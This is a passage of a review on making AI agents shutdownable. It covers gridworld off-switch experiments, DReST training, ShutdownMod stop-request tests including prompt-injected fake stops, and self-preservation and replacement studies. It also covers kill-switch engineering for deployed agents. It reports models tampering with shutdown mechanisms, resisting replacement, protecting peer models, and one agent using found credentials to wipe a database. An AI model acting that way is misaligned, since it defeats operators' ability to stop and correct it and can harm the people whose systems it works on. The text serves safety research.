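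One experiment placed a Q-learning agent on a small board, where it earned 10 points for each step on its work square and lost 1 point for each step anywhere else. A simulated person walked around the board and, when passing a button, pressed it to move the agent away from its work in a random direction. The agent could disable the button by going to it. The agent trained for 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps each.

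| How the person used the button | Reward in a trial | Did the robot disable the button? |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 9,967 | No |
| Only after training | 5,655 | No |
| During training, with an ordinary button | 9,945 | Yes |
| During training, with the simulation | 9,967 | No |
| During training, with the simulation but without the two-stage return | 9,758 | No |

The result with the ordinary button probably does not contradict the 2016 theorem about Q-learning, which applies only if the program records a forced move as the robot's own action. Riedl and Harrison's agent probably registered being moved as something that happened to it on its work square, which would have lowered its estimate of that square's value.

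With the simulation, the robot earned as much as one that nobody ever stopped, but this total includes simulated reward. The real robot spent 263 steps away from its work, and each earned 11 points less than a step on the work square, so its real work was worth only about 7,074 points. The two-stage return also proved necessary when Riedl and Harrison moved the button by one square and removed the penalty for being away from work. The robot disabled the button every time without the two-stage return, but still left it alone with the two-stage return. They did not prove that this would hold on every board.

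The method's main weakness is that it needs a convincing simulation. A gridworld is easy to copy exactly, but a simulation of a real warehouse would have to match how objects behave as well as how they look. The robot could learn to avoid the button if the work were harder in the simulation, or to press it if the work were easier. An agent that can tell the simulation from the real world can also detect that someone has stopped it, so the original problem returns. Riedl and Harrison add that they can't guarantee anything if the agent can inspect and change the software that redirects its sensors.

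A planner might have a reason to disable the button in advance, even if it could not detect the switch to the simulation. If its goal is to stack real boxes and it has read about the method, it can predict that a button press will leave it stacking simulated ones.

### Rewarding a random choice of running time

Thornley's POST proposal requires agents to choose at random between a shorter and a longer run when both are available. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) developed a reward scheme to train this behaviour and tested it on simple agents in gridworlds.

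In their main example, a run ends after 4 steps unless the agent steps on a button that adds 4 more. The best coin it can reach in a short run is worth 2, and the best in a long run is worth 3. The agent goes through a series of 64 runs on the same board, and it can't remember the earlier ones. In the ith run, a coin of value c earns it

reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

where a is how often the agent has already chosen this run length in the series, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most it could collect in a run of this length. The constant λ (lambda) is between 0 and 1, and Thornley and colleagues set it to 0.9. They call this Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST.

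Dividing by m makes the best coin in a short run worth as much as the best coin in a long run. The power of λ then penalises repetition. If the agent has chosen the long run ten times in a row, the best coin in the eleventh run earns 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 if the agent chooses a long run again, and 0.9⁻⁵ ≈ 1.69 if it chooses a short one. An agent with a memory could alternate between the two lengths, but an agent without one does best by choosing each length with probability one half and then taking the best coin available. Thornley and colleagues prove that every policy that maximises the expected reward over a series does this.

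They measure the result with two scores. Usefulness is the average share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the run length it chose. Neutrality measures how random its choice of length is:

neutrality = −Σ p(l) · log₂ p(l)

where p(l) is the probability that it chooses length l. With two lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. A split of 90% to 10% scores 0.47.

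In the journal version, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) report an average neutrality of 0.9945 for ten agents trained with DReST and 0.199 for ten trained with an ordinary reward. Usefulness was 0.900 with DReST and 0.936 without it. The DReST agents learned to collect coins about as quickly as the others, even though they had to learn both behaviours in each run.

The usefulness score doesn't count what an agent loses by ending a run early. An agent that always chooses the long run and takes the best coin collects 3 each time, while a perfectly neutral agent averages 2.5, yet both receive the maximum score. Thorstad's objection to neutral agents is based on this loss. Thornley and colleagues chose the measure because they expect an agent that always prefers the longer run to resist shutdown.

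Outside a gridworld, designers may not know m, the most an agent could achieve in a given time. Thornley and colleagues therefore left out the division by m on a board with one coin worth 1 and another whose value they varied. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 when the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10, so a rough estimate of m may be enough. But an agent with a neutrality of 0.5 can still choose one length 89% of the time.

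The agents learned with REINFORCE, because standard methods that choose actions by estimated value, such as Q-learning, can't learn to choose at random. DReST therefore suits policy-gradient methods such as A2C, which learned to disable the switch in the 2017 test.

These experiments don't show that an agent will accept shutdown. The trained agents pressed a button to delay their shutdown about half the time, as intended when they didn't have to give anything up to press it. The gridworld experiments didn't test Thornley's prediction that the agents would refuse to give something up for the delay.

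### Tests on larger agents and language models

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used two algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train neural networks with DReST on 976 boards, then tested them on 200 others. On the new boards, the DReST agents scored 0.75 for neutrality with PPO and 0.77 with A2C, while agents trained with an ordinary reward scored 0. The DReST agents scored 0.74 for usefulness with both algorithms, while the ordinary agents scored 0.67 with PPO and 0.64 with A2C. The ordinary agents had been more useful on the training boards. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from fitting too closely to those boards.

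They also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on written descriptions of similar choices. On 1,000 new prompts, it chose the best short option 564 times and the best long one 436 times. In another test, the model could raise its expected reward by influencing a human overseer, which reduced oversight. A model trained with an ordinary reward influenced the overseer on 91% of the prompts, compared with 47% for the DReST model. The reduction is large, but a model that had only learned to choose at random between two options would influence the overseer about as often as the DReST model did.

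A later version of the study, *Towards shutdownable agents*, uses larger models and a test that can distinguish between the two explanations. In each prompt, as in the paperclip example, influencing the time of shutdown raises the model's average score but lowers its score for every possible running time, so a neutral agent should refuse to influence it. The models had trained only on choices whose outcomes were certain, so this kind of prompt was new to them.

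| Measure | Qwen3-8B before DReST | Qwen3-8B after | Llama-3.1-8B before DReST | Llama-3.1-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of choosing the longer run when it is free | 0.995 | 0.487 | 0.789 | 0.502 |
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.620 | 0.297 | 0.418 | 0.227 |
| Share of prompts where paying was the most likely answer | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0.0% |

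By the end, both models gave the paid choice a probability well below one half, so they had learned more than to answer at random. How much this would help an operator depends on how the model produces its answers. A model that always gives its most likely answer would almost never pay to influence shutdown. If answers are instead drawn according to their probabilities, as they often are in deployed models, Qwen would still pay about three times in ten.

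The study also included prompts where influencing shutdown improved the score for every running time, so a neutral agent should do it. Qwen tended to do so, but Llama tended to avoid it. Llama may have learned the simpler rule of leaving the time of shutdown alone. An operator might welcome that rule, but it would make the agent less useful, and it differs from the behaviour that follows from POST in theory.

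### What a gridworld leaves out

Leike and colleagues regarded their boards as minimal checks. An algorithm that fails on a simple board is unlikely to behave safely in a more complex environment, but passing doesn't prove that a problem is absent. The failures of A2C and of Riedl and Harrison's Q-learner are therefore more informative than Rainbow's success. Both failures come from how the learner treats the steps during an interruption, which a larger environment wouldn't correct.

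Success is harder to generalise, because a gridworld allows only the forms of interference its designers built in. On the off-switch board, the robot can interfere only by pressing one button. In Riedl and Harrison's test, the person walks the same route whatever the robot does. Neither robot can persuade or mislead anyone, or find out what would make a person interrupt it.

One of the 2017 boards showed the agents whether a supervisor was present, which was the case in half the episodes. The board contained a shortcut that carried a penalty only when the supervisor was present. Both A2C and Rainbow learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. Rainbow had ignored the off switch, but here it adapted to the supervisor's absence, although it had no model of the supervisor beyond the signal for present or absent.

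Leike and colleagues warn that their measure of safe interruptibility can fail if the agent knows in advance whether it will be interrupted. Such an agent could go straight to the goal when it expected no interruption, and press the button that disables interruption only when it expected one. A system with a model of its operators could often predict when they were about to stop it.

The language-model experiments come closer to this situation, since a prompt can describe an overseer and a way to influence that person. But the prompts list the available options and what the agent would give up by choosing each one. A deployed agent would have to find its own ways to affect a shutdown, and even a neutral agent may use those that require it to give up nothing.

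## Tests of whether language-model agents stop when told to

The gridworld agents could interfere with a stop only in ways their designers had built in. Language-model agents do a much wider range of work, and researchers can test them by telling them to stop in the middle of a job. These tests measure how a model responds to a request in words, but not the reliability of a switch outside the model, such as a harness that stops calling the model regardless of what it has written.

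Most of the tests also can't detect a bias like the warehouse robot's, because the models don't learn from one trial to the next.

### A stop request in the middle of a job

ShutdownMod, which Biyani and colleagues released in October 2026, turns a recording of an agent at work into a shutdown test. They cut the recording off, add a stop request, and prompt a model for the next reply as if that model had been doing the work. The model can stop, postpone stopping, refuse, or check whether the request is genuine. After a check, it gets the result and can reply again. It can also try to keep working, but the test harness blocks all task commands.

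The recordings cover 150 pieces of programming work. Fifty are tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and 50 are from Terminal-Bench 2, where the agent works by typing commands. The other 50 are sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' conversations with coding agents. Biyani and colleagues gave each of seven models six kinds of request at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests.

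One request was a plain order to stop, and another was an emergency halt from a human overseer. The others were based on a production incident, a scheduled shutdown, the cancellation of the task, or a warning that the agent had used 95% of its budget of tokens, the units of text a model processes. A reply counted as non-compliant if the model delayed stopping, refused to stop, or tried to do more work.

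| Non-compliant replies (%) | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B (Alibaba) | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol (OpenAI) | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
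| All seven | 0.8 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

Qwen failed to comply in about one in nine tests on Terminal-Bench but in fewer than one in a hundred on SWE-bench. A developer who tested it only on SWE-bench would have greatly underestimated how often it fails to comply. The tasks may not account for the whole difference, because the three sets also used different reply formats and scoring rules.

These percentages leave out replies in which the model neither registered a decision nor tried to do more work, for example because it put its answer in the wrong format. On Terminal-Bench, such replies were 6.0% of the total, and the models registered a stop in only 90.3% of tests. DeepSeek did so in 71.5%. Some of the excluded replies may have been attempts to stop, but a harness that waits for a correctly formatted answer would leave the agent running.

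Biyani and colleagues also gave 19 models the plain order to stop on 50 SWE-bench tasks, with no way for the models to verify it. Fifteen failed to comply on 10% of the tasks or fewer. A Qwen model with 9 billion parameters had the highest failure rate, at 78%. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 failed to comply on 44% of the tasks, while the company's Opus 5 and Fable 5 complied on all of them, so results for one model don't necessarily carry over to others from the same developer.

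### Checking who sent the request

Agents read files, web pages and database records written by people with no authority over them. An attacker can hide instructions in this material, a technique known as prompt injection. An agent therefore has some reason to check who sent an unexpected order to stop.

Biyani and colleagues used digital signatures to let the agent tell genuine requests from forged ones. For each request, the harness creates a secret key and a matching public key. It signs the request, the task's identifier and the time with the secret key, then discards that key. The agent's instructions identify the trusted operator by a short code derived from the public key. When the agent asks for a check, the harness tests the signature with the public key and reports the result. An attacker could copy the wording of a genuine request but couldn't sign it without the secret key.

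In separate runs, the same requests arrived as plain text, with no trusted operator and no check. Biyani and colleagues report that without the check, non-compliance on Terminal-Bench rose from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen and from 0% to 23.0% for Fable 5.

Part of this increase comes from counting replies differently. In the runs without the check, every reply that did not register a stop was counted as non-compliant, including those the main figures leave out. The table below counts all such replies as non-compliant in both conditions. The last column shows how often each model obeyed a fake request planted in a file or query result it read during its task.

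| Terminal-Bench 2 | No stop registered, with check (%) | No stop registered, without check (%) | Planted requests obeyed (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1 | 47.5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5 | 6.7 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9 | 29.1 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2 | 4.0 | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6 | 7.3 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3 | 3.7 | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 6.1 | 23.0 | 1 |

Counted this way, six of the seven models still stopped less often without the check, but Qwen's rate roughly doubled rather than quadrupled. DeepSeek stopped much more often without the check, perhaps because it had trouble with the more complicated reply format.

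The instructions that identified a trusted operator, rather than the signature, may have helped the other models. The runs without the signature also left out these instructions, which alone may have been enough to make a model stop. GPT-5.6-Sol successfully checked the signature in only 6.9% of its Terminal-Bench tests, yet it almost always stopped.

Agents can also fail in the opposite way, by stopping for someone with no right to stop them. Gemini obeyed 26 of 32 planted requests, Fable 5 obeyed one and Qwen obeyed none. The three models that ignored genuine requests most often without the check, Qwen, Kimi and Fable 5, were among the least likely to obey a planted one. Training a model to stop whenever it reads an order to do so may therefore give attackers an easy way to halt its work.

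A signature check should help with both failures, but Biyani and colleagues tested planted requests only in runs without such a check. In the main runs on the two benchmarks, every completed check confirmed that the request was genuine, so the results don't show whether an agent would refuse a request with a false signature.

A successful check also doesn't guarantee that the agent will stop. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the non-compliant replies came after a successful check. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen failed to comply in 1.8% of the tests where it had confirmed the signature and 28.7% of the tests where it hadn't. Checking may not have caused this difference, because Qwen chose whether to check and may have skipped the check when it had already dismissed the request as fake.

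### The reasons agents gave

A separate AI model sorted the non-compliant replies by the reason the agent had given. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reasons were that the request looked suspicious (38.6%) and that the task took priority (22.0%). On SWE-bench, 52.1% of the replies included no reason. In another 14.4%, the agent's reason for continuing was that its work was nearly done, and this became more common towards the end of a recording.

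A model's explanation of its behaviour isn't reliable evidence of what caused it. But Biyani and colleagues also varied the request, which gives some evidence that doesn't depend on what the agents wrote. Without the signature check, the models failed to comply with 31.1% of the token-budget warnings on Terminal-Bench but only 3.1% of the emergency halts from a human overseer. Fable 5 ignored 70% of the warnings and 4% of the halts. Like the halts, the warnings told the agent to stop immediately, but a model may have read the 95% figure as a reason to hurry. Kimi, for example, wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

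Doubts about authority also appear to explain part of the pattern. On Terminal-Bench with the check available, agents described the request as suspicious in 70.7% of their non-compliant replies to the production incident. The non-compliance rate was about the same for scheduled shutdowns, but agents called the request suspicious in only 22.7% of those non-compliant replies and put the task first in 47.7%. Qwen's non-compliance rate fell from 21.6% near the start of the recordings to 2.9% near the end, mostly because it called fewer requests suspicious.

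Task cancellation is especially useful for testing why agents resist shutdown, because it leaves the agent no work to finish but still shuts it down. An agent that wanted to stay on for its own sake would have as much reason to resist as in the other cases, whereas one that wanted to finish its work would have little. In the main runs, cancellation produced the lowest non-compliance on all three sets, at 0.5%, 1.1% and 0.3%. This favours the explanation that agents resist in order to finish their task, although the requests also differed in how believable they were.

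Some of the recorded non-compliance probably came from confusion about the commands. On SWE-chat, 18.5% of the replies with a usable label accepted the request without asking for more time but chose the command that postpones a stop. The share was 46.2% among replies to the plain order to stop. Even so, a harness that followed the command literally would have kept the agent running.

### An unfinished task and a switch within reach

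ShutdownMod begins when the shutdown request arrives, so it would miss an agent that had persuaded its operator never to send one. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish instead put the shutdown mechanism inside the environment where the agent worked. The agent had to solve a series of maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. According to Biyani and colleagues' summary, some models tampered with the mechanism to complete the task.

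OpenAI's o3 often resisted shutdown, sometimes even when its instructions warned it about the shutdown and told it to comply. The first version of the study, from 2025, was titled *Shutdown resistance in large language models*. The newest version, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, has a narrower title, *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*.

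Critics argued that the models had received conflicting instructions and that it was unclear which to follow. They built a similar test for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted it as compliant only if it went straight ahead and let the shutdown happen. With the original instructions, it complied in 7% of 1,000 trials. Telling it in advance that it must allow a shutdown raised the figure to 84%, and telling it that this took priority over everything else raised it to 100%. The figure stayed at 100% when the instructions added that a newer model would replace it. With the clearer instructions, o3 and the smaller o4-mini complied in all 500 of their trials.

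All three models also complied every time when told to shut down after finishing the task. This is hard to reconcile with a general goal of staying on, since a model with that goal would have as much reason to resist after finishing the task as before. The critics concluded that unclear instructions could still lead to accidents, but that the test gave little evidence of a model pursuing its own survival.

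Schlatter and colleagues also tried clearer instructions, but some resistance remained. The critics tested that wording and agreed that it worked less well than their own. Whether an instruction works therefore depends on its wording, and 1,000 compliant trials don't guarantee that the same wording would work in a different setting.

A commenter replied that the critics had described the same reasoning that originally worried people, since Omohundro's chess robot has no wish to survive either. On this view, a model that obeys a clear order may still have worked out that staying on would help its task, but given the order more weight. Longer training on difficult tasks could change how much weight the order gets.

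One of the critics accepted that a model can reason this way about a particular task but thought the distinction still mattered. Developers can add an instruction that puts shutdown first if a model takes its goal from its instructions, but this may not work if the model has acquired its own goal that persists across sessions. A member of the original team agreed that the behaviour came largely from a drive to complete the task and said the team had never claimed it was a general survival motive.

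The two sides therefore agree on much of the cause and disagree about how far developers can rely on instructions. ShutdownMod supports both to some extent. Most models usually obeyed a clear order from a trusted source, but some put their task first even after confirming that the order was genuine. Biyani and colleagues point out that they tested only goals given in the agents' instructions. A goal learned in training might produce more resistance.

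### Models threatened with replacement

Other researchers have tried to elicit self-preservation by telling a model that it will be replaced. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models in fictional crises, some of which involved this threat, and found that some models acted against the organisation they worked for.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies, including this experiment, in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. Three of the researchers independently rated whether each study measured the behaviour it claimed to measure, covered the full range of that behaviour, and would generalise to real use. They judged self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence supports it but that evidence has serious limitations. The label describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely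 the behaviour is.

None of the 19 studies scored highly on whether its results would generalise. Uuk and colleagues note that their selection probably favoured striking results, because studies that find nothing attract less attention. They covered systems only up to mid-2025, so newer models may behave better or worse. They also doubt that anyone could responsibly run fully realistic tests of the most dangerous behaviours. If they are right, the results would remain hard to generalise however good the models become.

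*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) used a more controlled comparison. Each model received the benchmark results of a current system and a slightly better candidate to replace it. It was asked twice which one it recommended, once in the role of the current system and once in the role of the candidate. A model that relied only on the results would give the same answer both times. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which the model both times recommended the system whose role it was playing.

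Across 1,000 scenarios, 13 of 23 models had a rate above 40%. A version of Grok 4 had the highest, at 77.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the lowest, at 3.5%. Models were most inconsistent when the candidate was less than two percentage points better. They often cited the cost or risk of switching when playing the current system, but dismissed the same costs when playing the candidate. Six models still showed this pattern when the current system was known to produce more malicious or vulnerable code.

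This may not be self-preservation, because a model could simply be arguing for whichever side it was given. Migliarini and colleagues partly address this by also asking each model to judge as an outsider. Its verdicts as an outsider were closer to those it gave as the candidate than to those it gave as the current system, so the inconsistency came mainly from resisting replacement. But the model could still be playing a role, since language models are trained on many texts in which people defend their jobs and far fewer in which people argue for their own dismissal.

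Instructions also made a large difference here. Telling a version of Qwen3-30B to accept replacement reduced its rate from 76.6% to 32.1%. The same instruction reduced the rate from 33.2% to 3.2% in another version, which was trained to reason at length before answering. Describing the candidate as a further-trained version of the current system also lowered both rates. Migliarini and colleagues see the remaining 32.1% as a sign that the bias competes with explicit commands, but the model may also have sometimes failed to follow the instruction for other reasons.

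A low rate of resistance to replacement isn't always a good result. When Migliarini and colleagues used real benchmark scores and each model's own name, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to let almost any competitor replace it, including some with lower scores. Such a model would be easy to replace, but its advice on whether to replace it would be of little use to an operator.

Fortune (2026) reports on experiments at the University of California in which models acted to protect other models from being shut down. The study, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* by Potter, Crispino and colleagues, raises the possibility that models are generally averse to harming other agents. The models may also be imitating human writing, which contains many examples of people protecting friends and even strangers. Self-preservation can't fully explain the behavior, because the models were protecting others. The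 result matters for companies that use one AI system to supervise another, because a supervisor that won't shut down the system it is watching can't replace a human operator.

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) looked at how self-preservation relates to other kinds of behaviour. They ran 24 models through 904 conversations, 103 of which tested whether a model accepted oversight, including correction and shutdown. Another AI model scored each reply from 1 to 5. Models that did well on one kind of behaviour usually did well on others, but those with higher self-preservation scores tended to score lower overall.

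This exception is hard to interpret because a 5 on the scale normally means exemplary behaviour. If that also applies here, the models that behaved best in general were worse at accepting their own replacement or shutdown, and a good overall score could be misleading. If a high score instead means more self-preservation, the result is unsurprising. In a check on 50 conversations, the AI judge's scores agreed closely with human raters' scores, but the judge and the raters rarely cited the same faults to justify a low score.

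### Whether models recognise the test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently in real use. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from a test. With the stop request included, the average estimate was 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench. For SWE-chat, it was 0.43 before the request and 0.79 after it, close to the 0.81 for a reference set of genuine interactions. SWE-chat's lower scores suggest that replaying real conversations makes a test more realistic. They don't show whether the tested models recognised that they were in a test, because the judges saw only the transcripts.

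Models may behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes wrote in its reasoning that the shutdown in the maths test might be a trick, or that the real puzzle was to finish the problems despite it. A model that treats the shutdown as part of a puzzle may resist it more than it would in real use, while one that suspects a safety test may resist less.

Migliarini and colleagues added a line telling the model it was in an evaluation. In the version of Qwen3-30B that reasons at length, the self-preservation rate fell from 33.2% to 19.7%, while the other version's rate barely changed. However, the reasoning version's original rate had a standard deviation of 14.9 points between runs, which is larger than the 13.5-point fall, so the experiment does not establish how much the model adapted to being tested.

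### Attempts to steer a model towards stopping

Clearer instructions are the simplest way to make a model more willing to stop. Developers can also change its training, as in the experiments that rewarded models for choosing at random between shorter and longer runs, or alter its calculations as it answers. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (September 2026) tested the third method on a very small model. In each shutdown scenario, the model chose between STOP, which accepted the shutdown, and KEEP, which left the process running.

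The method changes the model's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. Farhad Davaripour, who ran the study, calculated how small changes at one layer would affect the model's preference for KEEP over STOP. He averaged the results over 24 training scenarios to get a single direction, v. During a test, the program can replace the activation h with

h′ = h + a‖h‖v

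where ‖h‖ is the length of h and a sets the strength of the change. A negative a should move the model away from KEEP and towards STOP.

Pushing every answer in this direction could disrupt unrelated work, so a classifier first estimates whether the text concerns a shutdown. If it does and the model would answer KEEP, the program tries up to five strengths, from weakest to strongest. It accepts the first that switches the answer to STOP without making the model much less likely to give a valid answer. If none works, it leaves the original answer unchanged.

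On new scenarios, the classifier recognised 72 of 96 shutdowns and mistook 8 of 96 other situations for shutdowns. Davaripour presented each scenario twice, reversing the order of its two answers. Among the recognised shutdowns, the model preferred KEEP in 84 presentations before steering, and steering changed its answer in only two of them. The share of STOP answers across all shutdown scenarios rose from 39.6% to 40.6%. No answer changed in the unrelated scenarios.

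In both successful cases, the model already preferred STOP when the answers appeared in the opposite order, so steering made its choice consistent across the two orders. Steering never worked when the process to be shut down was not the model itself. The study also did not test five changes in some other direction for comparison, so part of this small effect may come from having several attempts.

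The model also only had to choose between two labelled answers, and the steering program had the label for STOP. An agent in the middle of a job can carry on in many ways, most of which have no label. Steering also requires access to the model's internal calculations, which companies that rent a model from its developer usually don't have.

A developer could instead train a model directly on tests like these. Migliarini and colleagues advise against training on theirs, because a model could learn to hide the behaviour while its cause remained. Langlois and Everitt's evolution strategy similarly learned to deceive its supervisor. If the model's score improved after such training, the developer would need to confirm the improvement with tests that the model had not trained on and could not easily recognise.

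## How a stop is built into a deployed agent

A model that obeys every stop request in testing may still ignore one after deployment. Operators therefore need stop mechanisms that work regardless of what the model writes, and two documents from the summer of 2026 describe how to build them.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) make interruptibility one of ten principles in their report on AI agents, a companion to the Singapore Consensus report on AI safety research. Under this principle, people should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions safely at any point, and the agent should be unable to tamper with these controls. Developers should therefore put the stop outside the agent's reasoning loop, the cycle in which the model reads, decides and requests an action. Unlike safe interruptibility, the principle doesn't cover what a system learns from being stopped.

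The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice on 20 August 2026. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that the advice followed several incidents in which AI models acted without authorisation, and that the NCSC is still preparing the formal guidance that will replace it. The NCSC tells organisations not to rely on the safety features inside the model (Heaton, 2026, *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*) or on prompts alone (Turner, *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*). It says operators should always be able to "pull the plug" at once. It adds that ending the agent's process may not be enough, and that they may also have to cut its network access and its connection to the servers that run the model.

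### The process and the harness

An agent's harness runs as one or more processes on a computer, and the operating system can force a process to end. Whoever administers the machine can do this, such as a developer running a coding agent on a laptop or a company's IT staff. Once the harness stops running, nothing sends the model its next prompt, so the agent makes no further decisions on that machine.

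A background script that the agent started, or a job on another computer, can keep running after the agent's own process ends. Many servers also run a supervisor program that restarts anything that crashes. Unless the operator disables it, the supervisor may treat the stop as a crash and restart the agent within seconds. The agent must also not have permission to interfere with the operator's controls. Bengio and colleagues cite Huawei's rule for its HarmonyOS operating system, which forbids agents from disabling the "back" key or the functions that end a process.

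A stop in the harness can be more selective. Since the model acts through the harness, the harness can block all further tool use while keeping the session history, so a person can see what the agent was doing and perhaps let it continue. Often both the person using the agent and the company that runs the harness can trigger this stop.

Bengio and colleagues want developers to offer steps between doing nothing and shutting everything down. They cite IBM's "containment ladder", which starts by limiting how often the agent can call its tools, then isolates sensitive resources, and in critical cases triggers a kill switch from which the agent can't recover. Anthropic's Claude Code also lets the user redirect the agent while it works. The organisation that deploys the agent has to decide which step fits each problem. For example, it might slow the agent down after an unusual number of file searches,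 but end the session if the agent tries to reach the payroll system.

The harness can block only what passes through it. A command already running may continue after the harness has blocked all new ones, and a second agent may continue with work the first one gave it. Bengio and colleagues therefore assign responsibility for overseeing the whole chain to whoever runs the orchestration layer, the software that distributes work among agents.

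An agent's reply that it has stopped is weak evidence if its tools still work. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill" to test whether the agent has stopped. The organisation tells the agent to stop, then checks that it can no longer reach any systems and is no longer doing anything. The drill should include agents working as a team, because testing agents one at a time can miss what they can do together.

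### Credentials and the network

Agents use passwords, access keys and logged-in sessions to get into other systems. If an administrator revokes these credentials, those systems reject the agent's requests wherever it is running. Revocation is useful when the operator can't find every copy of an agent or every script it has launched.

An operator can revoke an agent's access without disrupting other systems only if the agent has its own credentials. If it shares a key with the company's website, revoking the key also takes down the website, so the operator might hesitate. The NCSC recommends giving each agent a separate identity and only the permissions its task requires, and letting its credentials expire as soon as is practical. Such credentials expire even if nobody notices a problem. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular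 recommends them because they stop an agent from working indefinitely. A proxy, a program that relays the agent's requests, can also add the credentials itself, so the agent never sees them and can't pass them on.

The agent keeps running after a revocation and can still do anything that doesn't need the revoked credentials. Some services also keep accepting an open session until it expires. A harder problem is an agent that has found credentials nobody gave it. In *Containing AI agents of chaos*, Vallas describes an agent at the company PocketOS that found a powerful credential in an unrelated file and used it to wipe the customer database and the backups in nine seconds. Revoking the credentials its operators had issued would not have prevented this.

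Cutting the network connection works no matter which credentials the agent holds. A company's network or security team usually controls this switch, or a cloud provider does if the agent runs on rented machines. The cut separates the agent from websites, databases and other agents, but the agent can carry on deleting files on its own machine. If the model runs on the same machine, the agent can also keep making decisions.

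The NCSC recommends restricting an agent's network access long before an emergency. By default, the agent should have only the connections on an approved list, and a proxy can hold any other request until a person approves it. The NCSC ranks these restrictions on four levels, from unrestricted access at the lowest to no external network and a locally hosted model at the highest. After stopping an agent with three permitted connections, the operator has only three places to check for work it left behind, which could be almost anywhere if the agent had open internet access.

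The NCSC warns that agents may find and exploit flaws in software that blocks the network. It recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks of their settings. Vallas, who works for the security company Goldilock Secure, argues that software should not be the last barrier and proposes physically disconnecting the network on demand. A physical break is harder for an agent to undo, but it may also cut off the operator's view of the machine, so the operator needs logs stored elsewhere.

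### The model's servers and the hardware

Most companies rent access to a model that runs on its developer's servers or a cloud provider's. The agent needs a reply from those servers for each new decision, so cutting the connection leaves the harness with nothing new to carry out. The company can block the connection, and the provider can suspend the account or withdraw the model. The NCSC recommends keeping the agent, its supporting infrastructure and the servers that run the model separate where possible, which should make it easier to cut one off without disabling the others.

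After a model is shut off, commands from its earlier replies still run to the end. Some harnesses also switch to another model when the usual one doesn't respond, so an operator who forgets this may only change which model runs the agent. A provider's switch doesn't stop copies of the model that other people run on their own computers.

Provider switches can also be coarse. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* recounts how a US export-control order required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not separate foreign nationals from its American users, so it disabled the models for everyone. A customer with no fallback would have lost its agents mid-task. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that such a shutdown could disrupt a business's workflows overnight.

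The owner of the hardware can switch off the machine, or in an extreme case the whole data centre. Switching off a machine stops every program on it, including other people's unless the agent has the machine to itself. Dedicated hardware is the highest level on the NCSC's scale for isolating an agent's computing. Mondaq considers a data-centre shutdown effective because third-party data centres host nearly all current AI systems. But a shutdown doesn't halt work the agent has started elsewhere, and some programs will restart when the power comes back.

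Personal devices are harder to switch off from a distance. A remote shutdown works only if the device accepts the command and its owner hasn't altered it to ignore such commands. Jason Rebholz, co-founder of the security company Evoke Security, told IT Brew that a universal AI switch is "near impossible to implement today" and compared it to shutting down the whole internet. Charlotte Wilson of Check Point, another security company, told ITPro that AI runs on phones, laptops and networks as well as in data centres, and that someone would have to find all of it before shutting it down.

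On 28 September 2026, Nvidia launched Sentry, which IT Brew describes as hardware-level protection meant to monitor and quarantine agents that go outside their boundaries. Proposals for chip-level shutdown go further. The processor itself would stop on an authorised command, or would run only while someone kept renewing its permission. In principle, this could stop an agent that had taken over all the software on a machine.

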